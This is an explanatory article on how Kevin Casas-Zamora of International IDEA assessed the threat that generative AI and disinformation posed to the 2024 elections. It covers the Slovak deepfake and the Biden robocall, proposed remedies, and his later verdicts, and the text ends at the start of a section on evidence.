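# Kevin Casas-Zamora on generative AI and disinformation in the 2024 elections

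## Who is Kevin Casas-Zamora, and why did the 2024 elections raise fears about AI?

Kevin Casas-Zamora is a Costa Rican political scientist who has headed the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance (International IDEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, since August 2019. In 2023 and 2024, as dozens of countries prepared to vote, he was among the officials who warned that generative AI and disinformation threatened those elections. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and is called misinformation when that intent is absent.

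International IDEA's official biography, *Dr Kevin Casas-Zamora*, lists a law degree from the University of Costa Rica, a master's from Essex and a doctorate from Oxford. The doctoral thesis dealt with state subsidies for political parties in Costa Rica and Uruguay, and political finance, the money behind parties and campaigns, remained a speciality. Casas-Zamora became Costa Rica's second vice president and planning minister in 2006, but resigned the vice presidency in September 2007 after the press published a private memo that Casas-Zamora and a member of the legislature had written, advising the government to campaign on fear in a referendum on a trade treaty with the United States. The country's electoral tribunal later cleared Casas-Zamora of electoral offences. From 2012 to 2015 Casas-Zamora was secretary for political affairs at the Organization of American States. The institute's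 member states unanimously confirmed a second five-year term in December 2023, according to International IDEA (2023), and Casas-Zamora still held the post in December 2026. Casas-Zamora came to AI from the study of elections and political finance, without a technical background.

### What International IDEA can and cannot do

Fourteen governments founded International IDEA in February 1995. Its members are states, and its *Statutes* (2023) require a state that wants to join to show commitment to the rule of law, human rights and pluralism "by example in their own State". Each member has one seat on a Council, which appoints the Secretary-General, approves the budget and can suspend a member by a two-thirds vote. Financial contributions are voluntary. Moldova became the 36th member on 3 December 2026, as International IDEA (2026) announced. The United States, an observer since 2022, left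 in January 2026.

The statutes allow the institute to advise, do research, train officials and bring people together. They give it no power to run an election, overrule an electoral management body (the public authority that runs a country's elections) or regulate a technology company. Tribuna's *Republica Moldova aderă la Institutul Internațional pentru Democrație și Asistență Electorală* (2026), a news report on Moldova joining the institute, also says that membership gives the institute no decision-making power or control over national elections.

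The report also gives an example of International IDEA's influence without power. During Moldova's 2025 parliamentary election, International IDEA sent the country's Central Electoral Commission weekly briefings on political advertising on Meta, Google, TikTok and Telegram. The commission used the alerts to demand explanations and began sanctions where advertisers had broken the rules. A warning from International IDEA's Secretary-General, if it works at all, also works by prompting others to act, because governments, electoral management bodies and platforms hold the means to respond.

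International IDEA also does advocacy, which it lists among its four ways of working, alongside producing knowledge, training and convening. In 2024 it ran a publicity campaign on the elections, and International IDEA's *#ProtectElections* credits the campaign's media advisories with some 6,000 press mentions. This is legitimate work for such a body, but it means that the people who warned about threats to elections were also trying to draw attention to elections.

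### How large was the election year?

International IDEA called 2024 the "super-cycle". In *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections*, Asplund, Bicu and colleagues (2025) counted 74 national elections, and the review's web page gives the number of countries as 62. Elections outnumber countries because some countries chose a president and a parliament on separate occasions, or voted more than once in the year, as Bulgaria did. Totals published during 2024 vary a little because governments called some elections at short notice and postponed others. VOA, the US broadcaster, used a count of 71.

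The figures for people differ far more, because they measure different things. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, they compare as follows.

| Figure in circulation | What it counts | Share of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| "Half the world's population" | Everyone who lives in the countries that voted, children included | about 50% |
| 3.7 billion | Electors in 72 countries, with local elections included | 45% |
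| About 3 billion | People who had the opportunity to vote | 37% |
| 1.6 billion | Ballots cast | 20% |

The United Nations Development Programme estimated the figure of 3.7 billion, which Mohan reported in *Business Standard*; International IDEA's *The 2024 Global Elections Super-Cycle* gives the figure of 3 billion. The "half" counts everyone living in the countries that held elections. About 2.4 billion people live in India, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan and Bangladesh alone. Casas-Zamora used the phrase correctly in the preface to the 2025 review, where he wrote of "countries with half the world's population". Shortening this to "half the world voted" overstates the number of voters by a factor of about two and a half.

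Even "a fifth of humanity" is a slight overestimate. In its note on method, International IDEA explains that the 1.6 billion figure counts ballots and should not be read as the number of people who voted. The total includes the European Parliament election and both rounds of two-round contests, so a French citizen who voted in the European election in June 2024 and then in both rounds of the parliamentary election is counted three times. But the institute itself refers to "1.6 billion people" on its web page for the review.

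### Why fear rose in 2023

Faked political media are much older than generative AI. Anyone with simple editing software can make a cheapfake, which is misleading media produced without AI, for instance by cutting, slowing or falsely labelling real footage. A deepfake is audio, an image or video that AI has made or altered so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Around 2023, many more people became able to make deepfakes. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and anyone with a credit card could buy access to image generators and voice-cloning services. By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had a program that could copy a voice from a 15-second sample. The company restricted access to it, but other, less scrupulous firms had comparable software, according to *Fake voices of Europe*, a case study by the International Press Institute (IPI) and the German newspaper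 taz.

Detection had not kept up. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, knew of no affordable and reliable way to identify AI-generated audio. Meanwhile, technology companies were rolling back their policies against misinformation. Two incidents four months apart then made the worry concrete.

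Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, a clip of just over two minutes began to circulate. It showed still photographs of two people and played voices resembling those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The two seemed to be discussing how to buy votes in Roma settlements, but the conversation never took place.

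The file spread quickly, according to the International Press Institute's timeline. Metadata date it to 10.04 that morning. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on the messaging service Telegram at 12.05. At 15.05 the former member of parliament Peter Marček posted it on Facebook, where it reached its largest audience. Denník N called it a hoax within an hour of Marček's post, the police issued a warning at 16.41, and AFP published its full analysis just before ten at night. All this happened during the 48-hour silence before a Slovak election, when the media may not report on the campaign and politicians may not comment publicly.

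The clip's maker remains unknown. Kőváry Sólymos traced it to a hidden private Telegram account from which Harabin had forwarded it, but no further. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats saw similarities between the clip and a statement issued the same day, in which Russian intelligence accused Washington of meddling in the election, but could not prove a connection. A prosecutor declined to open a case in January 2024, but by March the authorities had decided to investigate. Women Press Freedom welcomed the decision in a later update to *Slovakia* (2023).

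Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with almost 23 percent of the vote, against just under 18 percent for Progressive Slovakia. Because exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, some newspapers asked whether this was the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call that explanation reductive in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Distrustful Fico voters were less willing to talk to pollsters, which probably explains much of the apparent upset. Before the vote, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, more than half already believed stories about election manipulation, and pro-Russian sentiment was long-standing.

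The size of the clip's audience also suggests that it did not decide the election. Barca put the total at more than 100,000 views, while Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead. To produce that margin, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 148,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home. Neither is plausible for a poor-quality recording with an audience of that size, though the view count leaves out chain emails and private messages. In a press article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Progressive Slovakia's vice-president, Tomáš Valášek, doubted that the fakes had cost the party votes. The party's own analysis suggested that it had done better than Smer among late deciders. Nobody outside the party has checked that analysis, but it still carries some weight because a losing party has good reason to blame a forgery.

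De Nadal and Jančárik leave open the possibility that the clip did harm. Its reach is hard to measure because it spread through Telegram, and prominent politicians shared it with a public that was ready to believe the vote was rigged. The clip could have affected trust in the election without changing the result, but no one has measured that effect.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats not to vote on Tuesday and to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, soon admitted commissioning the call and said he did it to alert people to the danger of AI. The Phillips campaign denied any knowledge of it. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and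 cost a dollar.

Biden's name was not on the ballot, but he won easily on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. There is no good estimate of how many people stayed at home because of it. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

Both fakes were audio, which gives a listener fewer clues that it is fake than video does, and both arrived two days before a vote, too late for a correction to reach everyone. This made them the standard examples in the public debate of 2024. They show that a convincing imitation of a politician had become cheap and quick to make, but they are much weaker evidence that one can decide an election.

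### Where Casas-Zamora's views are on record

Casas-Zamora's views on AI and elections are scattered across speeches, prefaces, articles and the institute's own news items, and these sources are not all equally reliable. He has not written a book on the subject.

An article signed by Casas-Zamora alone in an outside publication, such as Americas Quarterly, is the best evidence of a personal opinion, because it has room for an argument and its author is responsible for every sentence. A speech is nearly as good if a recording or full text exists, since that shows what Casas-Zamora said, to whom and when. But a Secretary-General represents the institute in public and is responsible to a Council of governments, so a speech is also made on the institute's behalf, and staff may have drafted parts of it.

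Prefaces need more care because, although Casas-Zamora signs them and is accountable for them, some of the language is clearly standard institutional text. In the preface to the *Global State of Democracy* report, International IDEA (2024) promised knowledge about "the trends we are seeing and the lessons to be drawn". The preface that Casas-Zamora signed a year later for the review of the super-cycle has almost the same words, in a sentence that lists the same activities in the same order. Signing a preface is also weak evidence that he agrees with each finding that follows. Asplund and colleagues thank Casas-Zamora for comments on a draft, but the findings, including those on AI, are the ten authors' own. According to a notice at the front, the views expressed do not necessarily represent those of International IDEA.

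The institute's paraphrases are the weakest evidence of Casas-Zamora's own opinion. In October 2026, two staff members described his visit to Tirana in International IDEA's *Democracy, Dialogue and EU integration* (2026). They wrote that "discussions emphasized" foreign information manipulation and the challenges of digital technologies, but did not say who raised these subjects or what anyone said about them. Such a text is good evidence that a topic was on the agenda. It is useful evidence of Casas-Zamora's opinion only where it attributes a statement to the Secretary-General by name or title, and even then the wording may be someone else's.

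## Which dangers did Casas-Zamora say AI posed, and what remedies did they urge?

Casas-Zamora spoke about AI at UN headquarters in New York on 25 May 2023, four months before the fake Slovak recording appeared. Diplomats were preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN member states on the internet, data and AI, and International IDEA was among the organisations that commented. Casas-Zamora's *Statement at the Global Digital Compact informal consultation* (2023) mentions elections in only one sentence. He said AI could expand the "scale, reach and sophistication" of disinformation, which could be especially damaging around elections because it might erode trust in them.

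Most of the warning concerned other dangers. Opaque algorithms can amplify bias and inequality, and analysing huge amounts of data threatens privacy and, in the worst cases, gives "malign actors" a way to control citizens. A few companies own and control the technology, and Casas-Zamora said their private interests "most often trump the public good". Casas-Zamora also said unrestrained competition to develop AI was a risk to "the future of our species". Such language was common that spring. Five days later, the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. Casas-Zamora's later statements on digital technology in 2023 and 2024 do not mention that danger.

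On 11 December 2023, after the Slovak election, Annika Silva-Leander read out another statement at the UN in Casas-Zamora's name. *Informal Consultations on Science, Innovation and Digital Cooperation* (2023) goes further than the May speech on one point, listing "distorting election outcomes" among the risks, but gives no example from Slovakia or elsewhere. The passages on corporate control and a treaty for AI are nearly the same as in May, which suggests the institute was reusing a standard text.

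On 30 January 2024, nine days after the fake Biden call, International IDEA and two partner organisations published a policy brief on elections and online information. In their joint press release, *Tech firms, governments urged to combat digital election threats* (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2024), the three organisations warn that "bad actors" use AI to make deepfakes and to aim messages at narrow audiences. The release quotes Casas-Zamora as saying that social media and technology companies have "obligations to protect and support our basic rights as democratic citizens", but his remark does not mention AI.

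The most detailed account of what Casas-Zamora thought AI would do to elections comes from a roundtable the Nobel Foundation hosted in Brussels in March 2024. International IDEA's *Democracy, AI, and the Media* (2024), an unsigned summary, dates the meeting to "earlier this March" and says a public Nobel event followed it. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Fact & Fiction* (2024) dates that event to 5 March, so the roundtable took place between 1 and 5 March.

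According to the institute, Casas-Zamora opened the discussion by warning that generative AI made high-quality deceptive content easier to produce, that bots were imitating people and tailoring political messages to each recipient, and that growing uncertainty over facts threatened democracy's "capacity for self-correction". Voters can correct a mistake by removing a government that has performed badly, but only if they can find out how it performed.

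The summary attributes the opening reflections to Casas-Zamora but describes the risks without attribution, so readers cannot tell how much of the wording is his. It also misspells the name of the chemist Ben Feringa, one of the laureates present, which suggests hasty writing.

Casas-Zamora returned to the UN for the Summit of the Future on 23 September 2024. In his *Summit of the Future High-Level Interactive Dialogue* (2024), he compared reliable political information to clean water and complained that "the drinking water and the sewage are flowing from the same taps". He was referring to online political information in general. He mentioned AI in one sentence near the end, calling for a global framework to govern it.

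The water comparison is about how false material reaches people, whereas the Brussels summary focuses on how cheaply people can make it. If reliable reporting and fabrications arrive through the same feed, more good journalism will not solve the problem by itself. But a laboratory can test water against an agreed standard, while political claims are harder to judge because they often mix fact, opinion and prediction. A government with the power to decide which claims are harmful could use it against its opponents. In the December statement, Casas-Zamora shows some awareness of this danger by calling for rules on harmful content that do not undermine free expression.

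AI was one of several concerns for Casas-Zamora, even in the super-cycle year. His second speech at the summit that day, *Summit of the Future General Debate* (2024), deals with women's equality, extreme wealth, reform of the UN Security Council and the defence of democracy, and doesn't mention AI or disinformation.

The press interview and the signed article that deal most directly with these subjects both appeared after 2024. The Jakarta Post published the AFP interview, about disinformation, as *Foreign interference used as alibi in democracies* in 2025. Casas-Zamora's article, *The challenge of artificial intelligence for democracy*, appeared in the summer of 2026.

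### The argument as a chain

None of these texts sets out the whole argument about elections, but the May 2023 speech and the Brussels summary together give a chain of causes from the cost of making a fake to public trust in the vote.

| Link | Where it appears | How the text presents it |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing fakes become cheaper and easier to make | Brussels, March 2024 | Already happening |
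| Disinformation grows in scale, reach and sophistication | New York, May 2023; Brussels, March 2024 | Forecast in 2023; already happening in 2024 |
| Bots imitate people and tailor messages to each recipient | Brussels, March 2024 | Already happening |
| People become less certain of the facts | Brussels, March 2024 | Already happening |
| Voters make less informed and less independent choices | Brussels, March 2024 | A present threat |
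| Trust in elections falls | New York, May 2023 | Forecast |

In May 2023 Casas-Zamora said that "we have already seen" social media spread disinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and that AI "risks exacerbating" these harms. The Brussels summary, nine months later, describes AI's effects on disinformation in the present tense.

Public examples at the time justified part of that change. The Slovak recording and the Biden call supported the claim about cheaper production, but not the one about messages tailored to each recipient, since everyone who heard either fake heard the same thing. The summary states both claims equally firmly but gives no case or figure for tailored messages.

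Casas-Zamora treats the scale, reach and sophistication of disinformation as if they rose together. AI can make a fake cheaper and more convincing, but someone still has to put it in front of voters, as two politicians did with the Slovak clip. Many better fakes would do little damage if hardly anyone saw them.

Beyond that point, an election could suffer in two ways. A voter might believe a fake and choose a candidate because of it. Or voters might believe no particular fake but come to doubt everything they see, including true reports about candidates and the official count. De Nadal and Jančárik left open the possibility of this second harm in the Slovak case, and it fits the references to trust and self-correction. Repeated warnings that nothing online can be trusted may add to the doubt, a difficulty that none of the statements addresses.

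"Distorting election outcomes," in the December statement, belongs to the first kind of harm. This is a much stronger claim than the rest of the chain, because supporting it requires evidence about votes as well as about content or attitudes. But the statement lists it only as a risk, and describes disinformation, hate speech and harassment together without separating what AI contributes.

Casas-Zamora's argument is about the information environment, meaning all the channels through which citizens learn about politics and the quality of what those channels carry. The word "deepfake" does not appear in Casas-Zamora's UN statements or in the Brussels summary. A count of deepfakes in 2024 can therefore test only part of the argument.

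### The benefits that he named

In the May 2023 speech, Casas-Zamora discussed AI's benefits before its dangers. He said AI could be "key to revitalizing democracy" by giving people information to hold governments to account, helping marginalised groups take part in policymaking, and analysing what citizens say in public consultations. Governments could then fit policies and services more closely to people's needs, which he said would increase trust.

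The December statement adds that digital technologies lower the cost of collective action. A group that once needed an office and a paid organiser can now recruit and coordinate its members online. The statement also encourages states to develop norms for technologies that might strengthen democracy, such as online voting. Many election-security specialists oppose online voting because it is hard to let voters and observers check the count while keeping each ballot secret.

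Some of the benefits and dangers come from the same capability. A system that can work out what a district needs from thousands of comments can also work out which message will frighten a particular voter. Content that is easy to produce helps small civic groups as well as forgers. This explains why Casas-Zamora asked for regulation and never for a ban. But Casas-Zamora gave no more evidence for the benefits than for the dangers. Nearly all the benefits were things that AI "can" do, and Casas-Zamora, in both statements, named no country where it had done them.

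### The remedies and what became of them

The most specific proposal for elections, in the Brussels summary, is that political actors should clearly label any AI-generated content they use. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, the month of the roundtable, comes closest to putting this into effect. Article 50 requires companies that offer generative systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that they did so. The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to comply with the marking rule.

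Labelling rules work best on people who intend to obey them. A party that uses AI to illustrate a poster may add a notice, but whoever made the Slovak recording had good reason to leave one off. If labels became common, some voters might take the lack of one as a sign that a recording was real. Marking at the source is more promising because it doesn't need the forger's cooperation, but it fails if the forger uses software that adds no mark or removes the mark afterwards.

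The summary also says that Europe's existing rules, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), should be "promoted and widened", but does not specify whether that means more countries, more subjects or both. The GDPR is relevant to targeting because a campaign needs some information about a voter's politics to tailor a message to them. The regulation treats political opinions as sensitive data, which organisations generally may not process without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. According to the summary, common rules should be set internationally and enforced by states.

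Casas-Zamora asked for transparency each time, but the specific request changed. In May 2023 he wanted governments to mandate transparency of data sources and algorithms "to the greatest extent possible". The December statement calls on public and private providers to share the development of their code or algorithms openly. By September 2024 the request had narrowed to companies being more open about their ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts a user sees first.

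That narrower request fits the problem of shared taps and is more practical than full publication of ranking code, which would help outside researchers but also anyone who wanted to push false stories up the feed. When he spoke, the EU's Digital Services Act already required platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Such explanations give regulators and researchers something to check, though they don't remove false posts. Their value depends on whether regulators and researchers have the staff and the access to data to check them.

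Casas-Zamora's most ambitious proposal, made in both 2023 statements, was that the UN consider "a comprehensive legally binding convention for AI". Casas-Zamora credited the idea to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Countries that join must take steps to stop AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and processes, and membership is open to states outside Europe.

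This Framework Convention gives Casas-Zamora part of what he asked for. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and it leaves each state considerable freedom in how to deal with private companies, whose power was one of his main concerns. It also excludes national defence, although he had wanted humans to keep control of fundamental decisions, including military ones, "at all costs". When he spoke at the UN 18 days after the treaty opened for signature, he did not mention it and no longer used the word "binding". He asked for a "principled and inclusive global framework" for AI.

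Casas-Zamora had hoped the Global Digital Compact would take up the idea of a convention, but the compact that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024, the day before his speech, was a political commitment without legal force. In it, member states also promised an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, both of which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel and dialogue can inform and persuade governments, but they have no authority over companies.

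The Compact does commit states to refrain from internet shutdowns, as he had urged, but it provides no penalty for those that break the commitment. This remedy is of a different kind because the threat comes from the government itself. A state may cut off access in the name of stopping false rumours, but this also cuts off journalists, election observers and corrections. Pakistan suspended mobile phone services on election day in February 2024, citing security.

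International IDEA could act directly on one of the smaller recommendations, the December statement's call to invest in digital literacy. In 2024 it began a project called AI for Electoral Actors to train electoral management bodies and civil society groups, with five regional events and an opening workshop in Kuala Lumpur. The training covered ethics, regulation, online content and the use of AI to run elections (International IDEA, 2024). Microsoft and OpenAI supported the project. Their support does not discredit the training, but it is awkward given Casas-Zamora's warning about a few companies controlling the technology, since two of the leading companies were helping to educate the officials who would have to deal with it.

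General rules on AI have also been a poor substitute for rules on elections. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity* reviewed regional and global frameworks and found that many recognise the need for transparency and human oversight, but most neglect the use of AI to manipulate elections, the algorithms that amplify harmful content and the money to be made from disinformation.

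## How did Casas-Zamora judge the 2024 elections afterwards?

Casas-Zamora's opinion of the 2024 elections worsened over the next two years. In June 2025 he called 2024 a display of democratic vitality, but by the late summer of 2026 he thought its achievement looked "increasingly hollow". He blamed disinformation, polarisation, extreme weather and politicians who refused to accept defeat, and seldom mentioned AI unless the occasion was about technology.

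### From the first verdict to the Stockholm speech

Casas-Zamora gave an interim judgement in the preface to International IDEA's *2024 Global State of Democracy report*, which came out in September 2024, before the United States and several other countries had voted. He relied on two figures. Average turnout had fallen by ten percentage points in 15 years, and in almost 20 percent of elections between 2020 and 2024 a losing candidate or party rejected the outcome.

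He explained the refusals to concede as part of a cycle. Disinformation and polarisation, "among other variables", make it easier for losers to reject a result without good reason. When they do so loudly, the public comes to doubt elections in general, and more people are ready to believe the next loser who does the same. Casas-Zamora considered a "failure of perception" as serious as a real failure, because elections work only if people believe in them.

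This is close to the last part of his earlier argument, in which AI led to uncertainty over facts and then to a loss of trust, but he no longer started with AI. The loop can occur without AI, since a defeated candidate can allege fraud without a fake recording. Generative AI also can't explain much of the fall in turnout, which began more than a decade before ChatGPT.

Casas-Zamora left AI out of the preface, but the rest of the report treated it as a threat. The Italian news agency ANSA wrote on 19 September 2024, in *AI contributes to worsen the credibility of elections*, that the report listed the improper use of AI in campaigns among the causes of a decline in the credibility of elections, along with government intimidation, foreign interference and misinformation. The report also warned that AI could make surveillance and online censorship more pervasive.

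Casas-Zamora spoke at greater length on 10 June 2025, in his welcome speech at the *Stockholm Electoral Conference* (2025), where electoral authorities from more than 40 countries met at the institute's headquarters. He called the super-cycle "a remarkable display of democratic vitality", then listed what had gone wrong: disinformation campaigns, polarisation, violence and discrimination against women, distrust among voters, denial of results, and authoritarian leaders who used elections for their own purposes.

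He came closest to mentioning AI when he said that "digital disinformation buoyed by obscure algorithms and bots" had disrupted elections globally. Ranking algorithms and bots both predate generative AI, so the phrase need not refer to it. Casas-Zamora gave no figures or examples for this claim, but he gave both for climate, saying that extreme weather had disrupted at least 20 elections in 15 countries and that some 30 electoral staff had died in a heatwave in India.

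He recalled that at the start of 2024 the institute had thought the year might be an inflection point, when democratic decline would either accelerate or begin to reverse. He did not say which had happened, but he stressed that elections were resilient. By this he meant that countries such as Poland and Brazil had used them to reverse democratic decline, rather than that elections could resist disinformation.

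The institute had just launched its review of the super-cycle, by Asplund and colleagues. In the preface, Casas-Zamora wrote that elections had never faced "such a complex and daunting set of challenges", and gave disinformation, extreme climate events and denial of results as examples. He did not name AI, and he neither repeated nor disputed the review's finding that AI had disrupted the elections less than feared.

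### Two figures for disputed elections

In the Stockholm speech, Casas-Zamora also said that around 40 percent of elections in 2024 faced some form of dispute over their credibility. The 20 percent in the earlier preface measures something different, so the two figures do not show a doubling.

| | Almost 20 percent | Around 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020 to 2024 | 2024 only |
| What counts | A losing candidate or party rejected the outcome | Any dispute over credibility, from boycotts to party complaints |

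A party can dispute an election without rejecting its outcome, for example by complaining about the count in one district and then accepting a court's ruling. It can also dispute an election before anyone votes, by boycotting it. The 40 percent figure could therefore be correct even if outright rejections became rarer in 2024.

As Casas-Zamora described them, neither figure separates justified complaints from spurious ones. He later wrote that Nicolás Maduro stole Venezuela's 2024 election "in broad daylight", but an opposition that rejects a stolen result adds to the count in the same way as a candidate who invents fraud. The figures also don't show what caused each dispute, so they don't measure the damage from disinformation, let alone from AI.

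### A darker verdict

The institute's yearly data soon gave Casas-Zamora reason to be gloomier. In the preface to International IDEA's *Global State of Democracy 2025* (September 2025), he wrote that scores for Representation, the category that includes credible elections, had "collapsed to their worst level in over 20 years" during the super-cycle. Seven times as many countries declined as advanced. In the press release for the report, he blamed a "perfect storm" of resurgent autocracy and uncertainty, which he attributed to "massive social and economic changes", and did not mention technology.

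In a speech in Strasbourg on 1 April 2026, Casas-Zamora described a "toxic cocktail" of digital disinformation, cybersecurity risks, extreme climate events and polarised electorates, again leaving out AI (Casas-Zamora, 2026, *Speech by Kevin Casas‑Zamora at the Congress of Local and Regional Authorities*).

Casas-Zamora gave his bleakest assessment in *The High-Stakes Threats to Latin American Democracy*, an Americas Quarterly article that was online by early September 2026. He called the 2024 cycle a "triumph of the ballot box" that looked increasingly hollow, because the institute's global score for the credibility of elections was at its lowest in 30 years.

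Casas-Zamora's main concern in this article, which does not discuss AI, was that presidents and former presidents in Mexico, Brazil, Costa Rica and Colombia had attacked their countries' electoral authorities. He asked governments and parties to protect those authorities, ensure that people who undermine elections face political and legal consequences, respond jointly to electoral disinformation, and regulate campaign finance. He emphasised campaign finance most because organised crime is so powerful in the region. Campaign finance is also the subject he has studied longest.

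The survey data he cited also suggest that Latin Americans' loss of trust in their electoral authorities predates generative AI. The share who trusted them fell from 47 percent in 2006 to 26 percent in 2017, then recovered to 34 percent by 2024.

### The return to AI in 2026

Casas-Zamora wrote at length about AI a few weeks before the Americas Quarterly article. The opinion site Latinoamérica21 published his *The challenge of artificial intelligence for democracy* on 29 July 2026, and La Prensa published a Spanish version, *El desafío de la inteligencia artificial para la democracia* (2026), on 1 August. He wrote the piece for a seminar in Santo Domingo on AI and the running of elections. The programme, International IDEA's *Del diagnóstico regional a la arquitectura de confianza* (2026), lists him as the opening speaker.

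Casas-Zamora wrote that AI makes disinformation "cheaper, faster, and more convincing", and he had said much the same in 2023 and 2024. He also wrote that AI "can" amplify polarisation and that it "can" contaminate the information environment irreversibly or overwhelm electoral authorities. So after 74 national elections, he stated as fact that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but he presented its effect on elections as a possibility. He cited no incident or study from 2024 for either claim.

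The institute's Brussels summary of March 2024 used firmer wording about some of those consequences. Casas-Zamora may have grown more cautious since then, or the institute's staff may have chosen that wording.

In the article, Casas-Zamora paid far more attention to the people who run elections than he had in his earlier statements. He wrote that AI could help them analyse information, detect interference, streamline their work and inform voters in several languages. These benefits are more concrete than the ones he named in 2023, though he again gave no example of a country that had achieved them.

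He also raised the danger that AI could harm elections without anyone intending to deceive voters. Voters now get information about elections from AI systems, and he asked how anyone could ensure that it was "reasonably accurate and balanced". A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date can cause someone to miss the vote. Electoral authorities' own tools could also cause harm. Casas-Zamora warned that an "opaque decision" could damage trust as a viral falsehood could, and asked how to preserve human oversight when public institutions rely on automated systems.

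He mainly asked electoral authorities to prepare before a crisis. He wanted them to look for their own weak points, write protocols, train staff, get to know journalists and platforms, and communicate clearly with voters early on. The Slovak recording of 2023, for example, spread within hours, two days before the vote. Officials who first had to find the right person to call at Facebook would have lost much of the time they had.

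An electoral authority can do most of this without a new law. In 2023 Casas-Zamora had wanted the UN to consider a binding convention on AI and had warned of a risk to the future of the human species, but neither point appears in the 2026 article. He still mentioned powerful corporations, but mainly when he asked how smaller states and poorly funded authorities could avoid being left behind.

The new emphasis also suits what International IDEA can provide. The institute's *Member State Exchange on Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2025) reports that it held an online meeting on AI for more than 80 participants on 1 December 2025 and was preparing a guide for electoral authorities after workshops with 65 of them. The report covers Casas-Zamora's opening remarks in one sentence, on handling new technologies safely and responsibly. Microsoft had supported the institute's earlier AI training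 and was also a sponsor of the Santo Domingo seminar.

### Did he ever call the danger overhyped?

Casas-Zamora is not known to have said that the danger from AI was overhyped. Asplund and colleagues found that AI did less harm in 2024 than people had feared, but he did not adopt this finding in his later speeches and articles on elections.

In the 2025 AFP interview *Foreign interference used as alibi in democracies*, Casas-Zamora complains about governments that blame outsiders for their own failings. This complaint is not an estimate of what AI can do, so it is not an exception, though the headline might suggest one.

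Casas-Zamora gave his most measured judgement in September 2026, in the preface to International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026*. He listed four changes that were making the future less certain: rising inequality, the breakdown of the international order, polarised politics, and "ever more powerful algorithms" in more and more parts of life. He wrote that so far they were "aggravating, not transforming" democracy's old struggles. Across all countries and indicators, 81 percent of the scores had not changed.

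That sentence covers all four changes together and democracy as a whole, so one can infer little from it about AI in elections. It is also consistent with his earlier warnings, which were mostly that AI could aggravate existing problems. In May 2023, for example, he said that AI risked exacerbating harms that social media already caused.

### Why AI is missing from the texts of 2024 and 2025

Casas-Zamora may have come to think that AI mattered less. By June 2025 he had signed the preface to the review, so he probably knew its conclusion. If he still ranked AI among the gravest threats, a room full of election officials was an obvious place to say so. But on 23 September 2024, days after the first of the two prefaces appeared, he asked the UN for a global framework to govern AI, so his silence in that preface cannot mean that he had stopped worrying.

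He may also have considered AI part of disinformation and seen no need to name it separately. The Brussels summary had described AI largely as a source of deceptive content and of bots that imitate people, and he mentioned bots again in Stockholm. Nobody can confirm this interpretation from the texts, because "disinformation" covers a rumour typed by a person as well as a cloned voice.

The occasion probably explains more than either. Casas-Zamora usually discussed AI at meetings about AI or digital policy, and usually left it out when his subject was elections or democracy in general. The pattern has exceptions. In September 2025, in *Remarks at the Freedom Online Coalition, UNGA Side Event*, Casas-Zamora (2025) spoke about keeping the internet open and warned of authoritarian states that wanted to rewrite its rules, without mentioning AI.

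The two articles of 2026, written within a few weeks of each other, are the best evidence that his silence did not mean a lack of concern. He called the risks of AI to elections "real" in one, and left AI out of a list of threats to elections in the same region in the other. The omission suggests that he ranked AI below attacks on electoral authorities and money from organised crime. It is impossible to say whether he thought AI less dangerous in 2025 than in 2023, because he never said how great the danger was in either year.

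### A colleague's more confident view

Sam van der Staak, who directed International IDEA's work in Europe, was more explicit. In September 2024 he told ANSA that misinformation, cyberattacks and deepfakes were real threats and that campaigns increasingly used them. But he said people were more aware than five years earlier, fact-checkers were at work, and electoral commissions had staff and structures to deal with the problem. "Overall, we are able to resist better," he said, though he added that any new election could bring a crisis.

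Van der Staak distinguished between the number of attacks and the harm they do, a distinction that Casas-Zamora's lists of threats tend to blur. If defences improve as fast as the attacks, deepfakes can increase with every campaign without doing more damage. He gave no figures for this, and he spoke before the American election. His experience was also in Europe, where many electoral commissions have more money than those elsewhere.

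Casas-Zamora came closest to this view in Americas Quarterly, where he credited Latin American electoral authorities, especially Brazil's, with successfully organising joint responses to disinformation. In the article on AI, he worried about the authorities that could not afford such defences.

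## Does the evidence from 2024 bear out the warnings?

The 2024 elections confirmed part of Casas-Zamora's argument. Generative AI had made political fakes cheap to make, and they appeared in most of the countries that voted, but nobody has shown that they changed a national result. There is little evidence about their effect on trust, and the largest experiments on persuasion were not published until December 2025.

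### What International IDEA's own review found

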